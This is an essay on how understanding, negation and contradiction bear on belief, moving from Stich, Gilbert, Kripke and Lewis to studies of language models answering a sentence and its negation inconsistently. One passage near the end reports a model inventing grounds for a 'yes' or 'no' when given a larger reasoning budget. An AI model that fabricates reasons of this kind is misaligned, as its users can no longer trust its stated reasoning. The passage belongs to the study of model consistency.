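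Stephen Stich describes a still thinner case in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of a book he published in 1983. Mrs T, who had worked for his family, was a young woman when an assassin killed President William McKinley in 1901, and in her sixties she still liked to explain what the murder had done to the politics of the day. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She forgot what a president does and who George Washington was. A few weeks before her death she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but not whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was. (Stich admits to idealising the case a little.)

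Stich asked people whether Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated, and nearly everyone said clearly that she did not. He was arguing against theories that identify a belief by what it could cause in combination with other mental states. Suppose that believing something is having a sentence written in one's head. Mrs T's sentence can still cause everything it could before, since it would again lead her to conclude that McKinley is dead if somebody restored her other memories. On these theories she still has the belief, and a defender might insist that she does. Stich did not want to rest his case on intuitions, partly because people's judgments about what someone believes change with how the question is phrased.

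If we accept the common verdict, the case supports a modest understanding requirement. Mrs T loses nearly all her understanding of p, and she loses the belief with it. She may believe that "McKinley was assassinated" is the right thing to say about him, or she may believe nothing definite. Plenty of people around her know what an assassination is, but deferring to them does not give her the belief. It seems that a person needs some understanding of her own before deference to others can make up for what she lacks.

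How much a person must understand to hold a particular belief is vague. Stich's eight-year-old son would say that E = mc², but Stich was strongly inclined to think that the boy's belief was radically different from the one he would express with the same words after years of studying science. Stich also asked people whether future scientists with very different beliefs about hydrogen would share our belief that the *Hindenburg* exploded because it was full of hydrogen. People tended to feel that the answer was both yes and no.

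This does little to support the view that the ape believes without understanding. If the ape looks in the cup, finds it empty and turns to the other one, it has a far better grasp of what it is for food to be in a cup than Mrs T had of assassination. Anyone who says that the ape understands too little to believe what it seems to believe must be using "understands" in a sense unrelated to the reason Mrs T no longer counts as a believer.

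### Descartes, Spinoza and the library

Heck concluded that understanding a proposition is not sufficient for believing it. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested something close to the opposite claim. They read Spinoza as holding that we accept every idea in the act of grasping it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. They contrasted this with Descartes's view that we first grasp an idea and only then accept or reject it.

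They explain the difference with two libraries. In the first, a librarian reads each new book and tags it red if it is fiction and blue if it is not. In the second, the librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work but makes an unread novel look just like a work of history. Once both librarians have finished, one cannot tell from their answers which system they use. To find out, one has to interrupt them and ask about an unread novel. The first will say that she doesn't know, while the second will say that it is non-fiction.

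The first experiment applied this to 35 students who thought they were learning Hopi words. They saw sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" on a screen for eight seconds each. The word "true" or "false" followed most sentences, and on some trials a tone then sounded and the student had to press a button at once. Later the students had to say which sentences had been true. In the second experiment, women watched videotapes of smiling men and learned, before or after each face appeared, whether the man's happiness was real. The interruption was harder, because the women had to judge whether a tone was high or low. The table gives the share of items that participants later identified correctly.

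| Experiment | True, not interrupted | True, interrupted | False, not interrupted | False, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 55% | 58% | 55% | 35% |
| Smiling faces | 60% | 65% | 65% | 35% |

Interruption made people worse at identifying the false items but did not significantly affect how well they identified the true ones, as the Spinozan model predicts. With the faces, it made no difference whether the women learned that a smile was false before or after seeing it. Gilbert and colleagues took this to show that people cannot decide to start from disbelief.

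A third experiment had no interruptions. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then had to either judge sentences about it or just speed-read them. They judged false sentences correctly 75.5 per cent of the time if they had speed-read them a few seconds earlier, and 83.1 per cent if they had not. For true sentences, speed-reading raised accuracy from 91.6 to 95.9 per cent. Just reading a sentence seemed to have left students with something resembling belief in it.

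In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone extended the idea from memory to judgments about people. In two of its three experiments, people read crime reports and recommended a sentence for the defendant. In the third, they read about a student, under time pressure, and said how much they liked the student. The crime reports included statements labelled as false, which made the crime sound either worse or more excusable. Strings of digits crawled past as people read, and some readers also had to look for fives. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives some of the results in an essay reprinted on Read the Sequences. Readers who had to look for fives recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it worse. The other readers recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years respectively.

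### Guesses and informative falsehoods

The evidence from 1990 is weaker than it appears from the percentages. Each student in the first experiment saw only two false sentences with interruptions. The share of false sentences that students took to be true rose from 21 to 33 per cent, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. That rise also accounts for only 12 of the 20 percentage points by which correct answers fell. The other 8 points came from an increase in students answering that they had received no information about the sentence or had never seen it.

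It is also doubtful that the students grasped propositions. All they knew about a twyrin was that it might be a doctor, so they were in much the same position as Lisa with her suns. They had to remember whether a sentence had been followed by "true" or "false".

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, criticise the same sentences for a different reason. Learning that a "tica" is not a fox gives almost no information, because it could still be almost anything. Someone who wants to remember this has little choice but to remember the original sentence and mark it as false. Learning that a man does *not* own a television, however, does give some information about him. Hasson and colleagues therefore showed 20 students faces with statements about each person, marked true or false, and interrupted some of the trials with a tone. When learning that a statement was false gave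 the students little information, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast", they got the earlier result. When it gave them a lot, interruption affected memory for falsehood no more than memory for truth.

One explanation is that people store informative falsehoods as contraries. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?*, a blog post by the psychologist Lisa Fazio, gives the example of people who learn that "Amy is liberal" is false and remember that she is conservative. This would explain why the interruption does no harm, since there is no tag to lose. It also means that adults with a perfectly good "not" sometimes do without it, much as the child with the cups has to. (They may go wrong as a result, because Amy may have no politics at all.)

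The second experiment by Hasson and colleagues tested more directly whether people accept what they merely understand. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then decided as fast as they could whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised words that fitted the truth of the statement, such as "optimist", in an average of 626 milliseconds if they knew the statement was true, 698 if they did not yet know whether it was true, and 721 if they knew it was false. If people accepted whatever they understood, they should have recognised these words as quickly when they did not yet know whether the statement was true as when they knew it was. A general slowing caused by uncertainty does not seem to explain the difference, because uncertainty did not reliably slow recognition of words that fitted the falsity of the statement, such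 as "pessimist". The sample was small, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder raised a more general problem in a 2013 paper, "Spinoza's error". People who can't remember whether a statement was true have to guess, and they may prefer to guess "true". Suppose that someone remembers the label with probability *m* and otherwise guesses "true" with probability *g*. Her chance of being right is then

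- *m* + (1 − *m*)*g* for a true statement, and
- *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *g*) for a false one.

Suppose *g* is 0.8 and an interruption reduces *m* from 0.5 to 0.25 for both true and false statements. Her score on true statements falls from 90 to 85 per cent, while her score on false ones falls from 60 to 40 per cent. The interruption impaired her memory equally for both, but she appears to have had trouble only with rejecting falsehoods.

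The experiment with the faces shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. After an interruption, the women called 65 per cent of both the true and the false smiles true, so their answers did not distinguish the two. They may have accepted every smile and failed to correct some of them, or they may have forgotten the labels and guessed. Guessing does not easily explain why they favoured "true", since they showed no such preference without interruptions. But each 65 per cent figure is based on only 36 answers, so this is weak evidence against guessing.

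Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated the problem. In the first experiment they mixed in sentences that the students had never seen, and the students wrongly took 8 per cent of these for false sentences and only 3 per cent for true ones. Guessing might also have made the students slower to answer about interrupted sentences, but they were no slower. These are fair points, but a dimly remembered sentence may seem truer than a completely new one, and people can guess quickly.

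Nadarevic and Erdfelder used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. Their participants studied trivia statements from a source that was always right, a source that was always wrong and a source that was right half the time. Participants who knew in advance which source was which remembered truth and falsehood equally well. In 2019, Nadarevic and Erdfelder reported that distraction also weakens memory for the label "true". This is hard to reconcile with the Spinozan theory, on which true statements have no tag to forget. In *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, Street and Kingstone (2016) offer a related explanation of people's bias towards believing. They suggest that people are undecided and lean towards "true" when they have to choose. The bias disappeared when Street and Kingstone let people say they were unsure.

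The prison sentences are harder to explain as guesses, because participants were recommending a sentence, not trying to recall which statements had been labelled true. But false information can affect a judgment without being believed. Pantazi and colleagues (2018) cite many studies in which people based conclusions about themselves or others on information that experimenters had explicitly marked as false. A reader might remember that the defendant did not threaten a child and still feel angrier with him for having read that he did. On balance, the later work favours Descartes, at least against the strong claim that people accept everything they understand. Gilbert may still be right that disbelief sometimes takes more effort than belief.

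### Believing both at once

Suppose, though, that Gilbert is right. His theory and the negation requirement then seem to have an absurd consequence:

1. Whoever understands p grasps not-p.
2. Whoever grasps a proposition accepts it, at least for a moment.
3. So whoever understands p accepts both p and not-p, at least for a moment.

She would also accept not-not-p and every later proposition in the series. Oddly, this supplies the step that Maitzen could not find in Heck's reply, from understanding not-p to believing a contradiction, provided that understanding not-p means actually having it in mind. (Nothing suggests that Heck was thinking of Spinoza.)

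The argument fails because it uses "grasps" in two senses. In the negation requirement, grasping a proposition is an ability, which a person keeps even when she is asleep. In Gilbert's theory, it is an episode, such as reading a sentence at a particular moment. A woman who believes that the cup is full may be able to think that it is not full without actually thinking it. Gilbert's theory implies only that if she did think it, she would accept it for a moment.

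The same distinction protects Heck's conclusion. Gilbert and colleagues mention the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which adults understand but don't believe. Even if adults believed it for an instant when they first heard it, they still understood it after they stopped believing it, so understanding it is not sufficient for believing it.

The difficulty returns for anyone who says that judging p involves *actively* considering not-p and rejecting it. On Gilbert's theory, a woman who judged in this way that the cup was full would first have to believe briefly that it was not. A defender of the argument from judging therefore needs Descartes to be right. She also needs it to be impossible to reject something without understanding it, and Hasson and colleagues suggest a possible exception. Someone who hears that an electron has no single location at any given time may disbelieve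 it precisely because she cannot make sense of it. The defender can reply that this person rejects only a sentence, just as Bob may accept only a sentence.

One contradiction remains despite the appeal to abilities. Frege held that the thought that the cup is not full contains the thought that it is full. If so, anyone who actually thinks the first also has the second in mind. Then, if people accepted every thought they had in mind, nobody could consider a negation without briefly believing both it and what it denies. A Spinozan could reply that we accept only whole thoughts, not their parts. Sperber says something similar about a woman who thinks that the hypothesis that the Earth is flat is absurd: she has the thought that the Earth is flat in mind, but the larger thought containing it keeps it separate from her beliefs. This reply is sensible, but it concedes to Descartes that people can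 have a proposition in mind without accepting it.

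## What it shows when a speaker affirms a sentence and its negation

On Monday a neighbour reads Ruth the sentence "The shop is open on Sunday" and asks whether it is true. She says yes. On Thursday he reads her "The shop is not open on Sunday", and she says yes again. Her answers have several possible explanations. She might believe a contradiction, or she might not understand what she is agreeing to, but most of the other explanations are more ordinary.

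He first has to rule out simple misunderstandings. If he had asked "Isn't the shop open on Sunday?", her "yes" would have meant that it was. He must also mean the same shop and the same Sunday both times, and she must have heard the "not", which he can check by asking her to repeat the sentence. The table lists seven explanations that remain once these misunderstandings are ruled out, each with a further observation that would favour it over the others.

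| Explanation | What the neighbour might observe next |
|---|---|
| Ruth misunderstands "not" | Standing in front of an open door, she agrees that it is not open |
| She does not understand the proposition | She uses "not" correctly elsewhere, but has no idea what she would find at the shop if it were open, or if it were not |
| She has no settled opinion | She chooses "I don't know" when he offers it, and won't bet much either way |
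| She has changed her mind | When he repeats Monday's question she says no, and she goes on saying no |
| She has two contradictory beliefs, both active at once | With both sentences in front of her, she firmly agrees to each and turns down "I don't know" |
| She keeps two beliefs in separate compartments | Her answer changes back and forth with the topic of conversation, she acts on each answer, and she gives one up when he puts them together |
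| She is not stating her own view | Her answer depends on who is asking, but what she does on Sunday does not |

Ruth's answers are evidence about her grasp of negation only if she misunderstands "not", and even then the problem may be with her English. She may use the Polish word for "not" faultlessly. Misunderstanding "not" also wouldn't show that she has no belief about the shop. If she ignores the "not", takes both sentences to mean that the shop is open, and goes there to shop every Sunday, she believes that it is open.

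It is hard to imagine an adult failing to understand a proposition about a shop, but easier to imagine it with "The bond market is open on Sunday". Someone who knows nothing about bonds could agree to this sentence and to its negation, much as Sperber's Bob could put "not" into a doctrine he did not understand.

Behaviour alone may not distinguish a person who is undecided from one who believes both a sentence and its negation. Someone who is undecided about whether the shop is open on Sunday may plan to buy bread there that day and also put a spare loaf in the freezer, and someone who believed both that it is open and that it is not might do the same. It therefore helps to offer "I don't know" as an answer, as Street and Kingstone did.

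### Can anyone believe both?

Many philosophers would reject the explanation that Ruth has two contradictory beliefs active at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions of the law of non-contradiction in Aristotle: nothing can both have and lack a property at the same time and in the same respect; opposite assertions are never true together; and nobody can believe that the same thing is and is not. He used the first to argue for the third, reasoning that a belief and the belief that contradicts it are contrary properties of the believer, and that nothing has contrary properties at the same time.

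The argument's weak point is the premise that the two beliefs are contrary properties. Their contents conflict, but it doesn't follow that one person can't have both. Two drawings with conflicting contents, one of the shop with its shutters up and one with them down, can hang on the same wall.

Adler argues that nobody can sincerely assert both p and not-p in a single exchange, because believing something means taking it to be true and asserting it means presenting it as true. This reason applies to beliefs but not to drawings. The argument is persuasive for beliefs held in full awareness, but Ruth gave her answers three days apart, so it may not apply to her.

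Kimhi wants a stronger result. He thinks of judging that p and judging that not-p as two acts of one capacity, and he holds that Aristotle's principles about things, assertions and minds are fundamentally the same. As Narboux explains, Kimhi blames Frege for separating them. If an act of judging is distinct from its content, we cannot tell from a law about contents which acts can occur together, and the example of the drawings depends on this. Kimhi denies that "Ruth thinks that the shop is open" adds anything to the sense of "the shop is open".

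If "Ruth thinks that" adds nothing, then Ruth cannot think both that the shop is open and that it is not, because supposing that she does would amount to supposing that the shop both is and is not open. But the same reasoning would also mean that Ruth cannot think the shop is open while her husband thinks it isn't. Kimhi would have to explain why two judgments exclude each other when one thinker makes them but not when two thinkers do. He could say that one thinker's judgments belong to a single consciousness. But then his principle, like Adler's, applies only to judgments that the thinker holds together, and it is an open question whether Ruth holds hers together.

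The philosopher Graham Priest looks like a counterexample even to the restricted principle. Priest (1998) thinks it is rational, and even obligatory, to believe that the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", is both true and false. If the sentence is true, then what it says holds, so it is not true. If it is not true, then what it says holds, so it is true. Most philosophers look for a mistake in this reasoning, but Priest accepts the result, knowingly and after decades of argument. He defends only some contradictions. He says it would be irrational to believe that he is a fried egg, and so irrational to believe that he both is and is not one. He rejects the rule that everything follows from a contradiction, because under that rule his view of the liar sentence would commit him to being a fried egg.

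David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators*, dismissed this kind of view because he held that no truth could have a true negation. He admitted that this was dogmatic, and that he could not defend it against people who had called so much into question. But even if Lewis is right that Priest's belief is false, Priest may still hold it.

A better way to defend Aristotle is to claim that Priest does not use "not" with its ordinary meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this objection and a reply to it in its entry on the view that some contradictions are true. The reply is that logicians have several theories of what "not" means in ordinary language, so a critic cannot simply assume that the classical one is correct. This seems fair to me as a point about method, and Priest's usage supports him, since he uses "not" much as everyone else does when talking about everyday things.

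Priest also distinguishes accepting not-p from rejecting p, so he can accept the negation of the liar sentence without rejecting the liar sentence. If Ruth agrees on Thursday that the shop is not open on Sunday, the neighbour can ask whether she now rejects the suggestion that it is open. Nearly anyone would reject it. If Ruth does, her position differs from Priest's, and we still need to explain why she said yes on Monday.

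### Pierre in London

In "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979), Saul Kripke describes a speaker who contradicts himself without making a mistake in logic. Pierre lives in France and speaks only French. He hears about London and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without translating it into French. He then says "London is not pretty". He doesn't realise that the city he lives in is the one he heard about in France, so he stands by both statements.

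We ordinarily assume that people believe what they sincerely assent to, and that a translation of their words reports the same belief. On those assumptions, does Pierre believe that London is pretty? Kripke considers four verdicts and finds something wrong with each:

- *Pierre now believes only that London is not pretty.* Then he has changed his mind since leaving France. But he has not taken back anything he said in French.
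- *He believes only that London is pretty.* But he speaks English just as his neighbours do, and we would say that they believe London is not pretty. If an electric shock wiped out his French past, he would be exactly like them, and a shock that destroys memories cannot give him a new belief.
- *He believes neither.* This has the drawbacks of both previous verdicts.
- *He believes both.* Then he has contradictory beliefs. But Pierre might be a leading logician, who would never let a contradiction pass, and he still could not discover his error by logic. He is missing a piece of information.

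Kripke offers no solution. Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, accepts that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty, but denies that his beliefs are inconsistent. Lewis imagines a world in which the English beautified Bristol and renamed it after Sir Ogdred Londer, so that the French called it "Londres", while London fell into decay. Everything Pierre believes could be true in that world, and he would not be surprised to learn that he lived in it. So the words "that London is pretty" do not fully describe how Pierre takes things to be. They are a correct report partly because the city he heard about happens to be London.

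Others disagree. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that we have no justification for ascribing either belief to Pierre. *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* mentions the popular reply to Kripke that people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. No doubt they do, but that doesn't explain why a perfect logician in Pierre's position could not resolve the contradiction. Lewis's account explains this, since on his view there is no inconsistency for Pierre to find.

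Kripke's second example needs only one language. Peter learns that Paderewski was a famous pianist. He later hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. This is the same man, but Peter has a low opinion of politicians' musical abilities and assumes that he is someone else. Peter agrees that Paderewski had musical talent and, with the politician in mind, that Paderewski had no musical talent.

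This adds an eighth explanation to the neighbour's list. Ruth may buy her bread in one part of a building and have heard that her nephew works in "the shop", without realising that they are the same shop. The neighbour should ask her whether they are the same. If she says they aren't, her two answers are not evidence that she misunderstands "not" or either of the sentences.

### Nassau Street

Now suppose that Ruth knows there is only one shop. She could still be in the position Lewis was once in. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railway would differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

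Lewis says he believed each of the three statements but not their conjunction. His beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. The belief about the street was in one fragment and the belief about the railway in another, and both fragments contained the belief that the two were parallel. When he noticed the problem, he immediately decided that both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

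Believing p and believing not-p is therefore not the same as believing "p and not-p". To believe the conjunction, Ruth would have to combine the two in one thought, which she may never have done. If she believed it and drew every consequence that classical logic allows, she would end up believing that the shop was on the moon. Lewis thinks that people can avoid this by reasoning classically within each fragment, because no single fragment contains both p and not-p. On this view, a person need not believe what follows from two of her beliefs taken together, since they may belong to different fragments, but this limit doesn't apply to inferences from a single premise.

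A person can be fairly confident of each of several statements that can't all be true, which could account for beliefs like Lewis's. If exactly one of three statements is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, each has a two-thirds chance of being true. Ruth's case is different because the probabilities of p and not-p must add up to one, so nobody with consistent degrees of confidence can be more than half sure of both at once. If Ruth is nine-tenths sure of what she says on Monday and equally sure of what she says on Thursday, she must have changed her mind or be drawing on different information.

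Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, argue that everyone's beliefs are like this. On their view, a contradiction within one fragment triggers revision, but a contradiction between fragments need not. They rely partly on Gilbert's experiments, which later work has weakened, but they have other evidence. In one experiment, people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. They read in the fifth that the room where the fire began contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and in the sixth that it contained neither. Ten minutes later, 90 per cent still mentioned these materials when answering questions such as why the fire had been so intense, although more than 90 per cent could recall the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that they believed both messages, assuming that a person believes whatever she relies on in drawing real conclusions.

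That assumption is generous, because the participants had to say why the fire was intense, and the correction took away their only explanation without supplying another. They may have been completing a story from the details they had been given, more than stating their own view.

A Swedish study that Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite is more like Ruth's case. Participants agreed that it can be morally permissible to do something that might harm the innocent. The experimenters then changed "permissible" to "forbidden", and some participants did not notice and defended the altered statement as their own. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that these people held both opinions and that different circumstances brought out each one. But people who think they have already given an answer have a reason to defend it, whether or not they held that opinion before. Bendaña and Mandelbaum add that such effects persist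 in later decisions. This suggests that the participants were not just saving face, but it is as consistent with a change of mind as with opposite opinions held in two compartments.

Assigning a person's inconsistent beliefs to separate compartments explains something if we can predict from the setting which answer the person will give. Postulating a compartment for every inconsistency without such predictions only renames the inconsistency. Conditioning shows a similar pattern. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food, then stops salivating at the bell after enough trials without food in a second room. Back in the first room, it salivates again without any new training. Humans show the same effect. These may be associations rather than beliefs, but the neighbour should look for the same return of the old response in the old setting with Ruth.

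Anyone attributing beliefs to the speaker should also look at what she does. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes fragmentation as having information available to guide behaviour for some purposes but not others. He says the open problems include how to model such believers and how to judge whether they are rational.

### Three theories of belief

Suppose Ruth passes the test for compartments. Whenever she plans Sunday lunch, she says the shop is open on Sunday and puts off buying bread until then. She says it is not open on Sunday whenever she talks about her nephew, who works there, and she invites him over for the day. She has never considered the two statements together. Does she believe the shop is open on Sunday?

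The definition of belief makes little difference to the other explanations. If Ruth was guessing or being polite, no major theory implies that she believed both sentences. If her beliefs were held in separate compartments, three kinds of theory imply different answers about whether she believed both.

Davidson held that a speaker's beliefs are those that the best overall interpretation of her words and actions assigns to her, and that a good interpretation makes her largely consistent. An interpreter who has heard only two yeses should therefore consider almost any other explanation before attributing a flat contradiction to the speaker. But the lunches and the invitations make those other explanations less plausible. In his later essays on irrationality, Davidson accepted that someone can believe p and believe not-p if something keeps the beliefs apart, though he thought that nobody could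 believe the conjunction. So he could say that Ruth has both beliefs.

Daniel Dennett also ties belief to interpretation, but puts more emphasis on prediction. We treat someone as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe and want, and predict what she will do. If we say Ruth believes the shop is open, we can predict that she will put off buying bread. If we say she believes it is not open, we can predict that she will invite her nephew. We can't predict from either attribution what she will do if her nephew offers to bring the bread from work on Sunday. Dennett thinks of beliefs as useful abstractions, like centres of gravity, not as objects in the head. He can therefore say there is no further fact about which belief she really has.

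Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing the shop is open means having most of a characteristic set of dispositions, such as to say that it is open, to go there for bread, to feel surprised if the door is locked, and to draw the obvious conclusions. Many people have only some of the dispositions that go with a belief. For example, a man reads that the bridge on his way to work is closed, and would tell anyone who asked, but for days he keeps driving towards it. Schwitzgebel calls such cases "in-between" because it is not quite right to say either that the man believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't.

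On Schwitzgebel's theory, Ruth looks like another in-between case. She cannot easily have both beliefs in full, because the dispositions that go with one interfere with those that go with the other. This verdict is reasonable, but it also fits someone who has half forgotten the opening hours and would hesitate where Ruth is confident. To distinguish the two people, Schwitzgebel has to list what each would do in which setting. He would probably be happy to do so, since on his view that list contains everything there is to know about what they believe.

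The third kind of theory gives the simplest answer. Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum think of a belief as a representation that a person stores and uses in reasoning. If Ruth has stored "The shop is open on Sunday" in one fragment and "The shop is not open on Sunday" in another, she has two contradictory beliefs. Philosophers often call the store a "belief box". Bendaña and Mandelbaum report two objections to this picture: Schwitzgebel's, that it makes belief all or nothing, and Dennett's, that it treats an abstraction as a thing. Bendaña and Mandelbaum reply that the box is only a convenient way of saying that a state is a belief because of its role in the mind.

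This theory distinguishes Ruth from someone who makes up an answer each time, because only Ruth has stored her answers. But it is harder to find out what a person has stored than what she does. Stich's case of Mrs T, who could still repeat a sentence she no longer understood, also suggests that storing a sentence is not enough for belief.

Negation also has a particular role in the theory, because Bendaña and Mandelbaum find it easiest to treat consistency as mainly a matter of form. If "open on Sunday" and "not open on Sunday" end up in the same fragment, the conflict can be detected from their form alone. But if Ruth has stored the second belief as "shut on Sunday", she must also have learned that "open" and "shut" exclude each other, since nothing in their form shows it. An adult learns such things easily. A child who has "full" and "empty" but no general "not" has to learn each pair of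 contraries separately to detect any conflict. Until she has learned that two words exclude each other, she could hold both beliefs in a single fragment without anything prompting her to give one up.

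## How language models answer a sentence and its negation

A language model is a program that has learned, from a vast amount of text, how likely each word or part of a word is to come next in a given text. It produces an answer by picking one such piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A model with "reasoning" switched on writes out some working in this way before it answers.

If Ruth's neighbour put his questions about the shop to a language model, it might answer the same question "yes" today and "no" tomorrow even though nothing had changed, because it usually picks its words partly by chance. A new conversation also normally contains nothing from the previous one, so a model that receives the two sentences in separate conversations can't compare its second answer with its first, as Ruth can when she remembers on Thursday what she said on Monday.

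### Measuring negation consistency

A model is negation-consistent about p if it answers "yes" to either p or not-p and "no" to the other. If it gives probabilities instead, the two must add up to one.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "The shop is open on Sunday" and 0.5 to "The shop is not open on Sunday". These add up to 1.3, but consistent probabilities would add up to 1. Someone who treated them as fair prices would pay 80p for a ticket worth £1 if the shop is open, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it is not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she would lose 30p either way. We can't tell from the sum which probability is wrong, because lowering the second to 0.2 or the first to 0.5 would restore consistency.

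Whether a model's answers to a sentence and its negation look consistent can depend on whether we compare verdicts or probabilities. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.52 add up to only 0.07 more than the required 1, but both count as "yes" if the threshold is 0.5. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35 exceed 1 by 0.3 but still give opposite verdicts. Neither comparison measures accuracy, since a model that gave 0.9 to every falsehood and 0.1 to its negation would be perfectly consistent.

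### Early failures

Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze reported in 2020 that the models of the time hardly distinguished "Birds can ___" from "Birds cannot ___" when filling in the blank. In 2023 Truong and colleagues gave GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT six tests of negation. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), the models were often insensitive to whether a sentence contained a negation. Larger models did no better and sometimes worse, unless their developers had also trained them to follow instructions.

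Another study from 2023, *Say What You Mean!* by Jiangjie Chen and colleagues, gave models keywords and asked them to write a true sentence. When the sentence had to be negative to be true, as in "Lions don't live in the ocean," the models often wrote something false. Yet they could answer the corresponding yes-or-no question correctly. So a model's failure to handle a negation in one task was already poor evidence that it would fail in another.

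Two papers from a conference in November 2025 found that models still had difficulty with negation. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, added negations to the texts in existing tests of whether a model can recognise fabricated statements. Given four worked examples, Llama 3 8B judged 73 per cent of the original items in one collection correctly and 51 per cent of the negated ones, and Qwen3 4B fell from 58 to 48 per cent. Seo and colleagues report these scores for four models, all small. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, tried to help models by adding warnings to the prompt or assigning them a persona. Overall accuracy rose by at most 3.17 percentage points, though it rose by up to 25.14 per cent on one category of item, called distractor negation. Reordering a prompt without changing its meaning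 also affected the results, which is a reason for caution about any single wording, including those used in the later studies.

### Contradictions within one answer

A model can contradict itself in several ways, and a test for one may miss the others. It can assert p and not-p within a single answer, or affirm p in one conversation and not-p in another. It can also answer "yes" to both "Is it true that p?" and "Is it false that p?", where only the wording around p changes.

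The best recent evidence about contradictions within a single statement comes from a control condition in a study of Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence can be true, since it often rains without the speaker believing it, but nobody can sensibly assert it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 200 everyday propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" and "but it isn't". They asked the models to imagine that a woman called Robin had sincerely made the statement and say whether it made sense.

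Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models, each with reasoning off and on. Eleven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the twelfth was Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them. Only Haiku with reasoning on departed from this order. It also rejected Moore's sentence in all the reasoning traces Zheng and colleagues analysed in which the sentence appeared without further context.

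The ranking is informative because "but I don't believe that" sounds as odd as "but it isn't", so a model that only reacted to an unexpected ending would have no reason to treat "but it isn't" as worse. Still, the contradiction here is Robin's. The experiment shows that these models can usually recognise a contradiction when they are shown both halves, but it doesn't show how often they produce one themselves, particularly in a long answer where the two halves may be several pages apart.

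### Separate conversations

When a model is asked about a sentence in one conversation and its negation in another, it cannot detect a conflict between its answers. The answers will be consistent only if whatever produces the first answer also produces the opposite answer to the second question.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of comparison questions with the two items swapped. One pair compared the Ajay River, in India, with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, and in one of these it explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that "south of" is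 not meaningful for places on different continents.

"The river is south of the salt flat" and "The salt flat is south of the river" are contraries, because both would be false if the two places were on the same latitude. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore filtered out pairs where a model could defensibly give the same answer to both questions. They asked each model each remaining question ten times. They counted a pair as a failure only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and two further conditions were met, so an occasional chance error would not be enough.

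GPT-4o-mini failed on 13.49 per cent of the 4,834 pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 1.84 per cent. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on only two pairs, or 0.04 per cent. The prompt told every model to think step by step, so Sonnet was asked to reason even without this setting. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised the limit on Sonnet's extended reasoning from 1,024 tokens (the pieces of text it generates) to 64,000, the failure rate rose slightly. On some questions, Sonnet declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit but made up grounds for a "yes" or a "no" under the higher one. All these models date from 2024 and 2025.

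In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used literal negations and a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning off. Each of their 160 items contained a short text and three labels, exactly one of which applied. In one set, for example, the labels classified a hypothesis as definitely true, definitely false or neither, given a premise. For each label X, they asked the model separately whether it was true that the label was X and whether it was true that the label was *not* X, which made 480 pairs of questions.

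They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways, by reading off the probability it assigns to "yes" as the first word of its answer and by asking it to write down a number. They also tested Jev, a system that returns a probability instead of text. Its developer, the company TypeSafe, trained it specifically to give good probabilities.

| System and method | Average distance of the sum from one | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
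|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first word | 0.293 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written number | 0.122 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |

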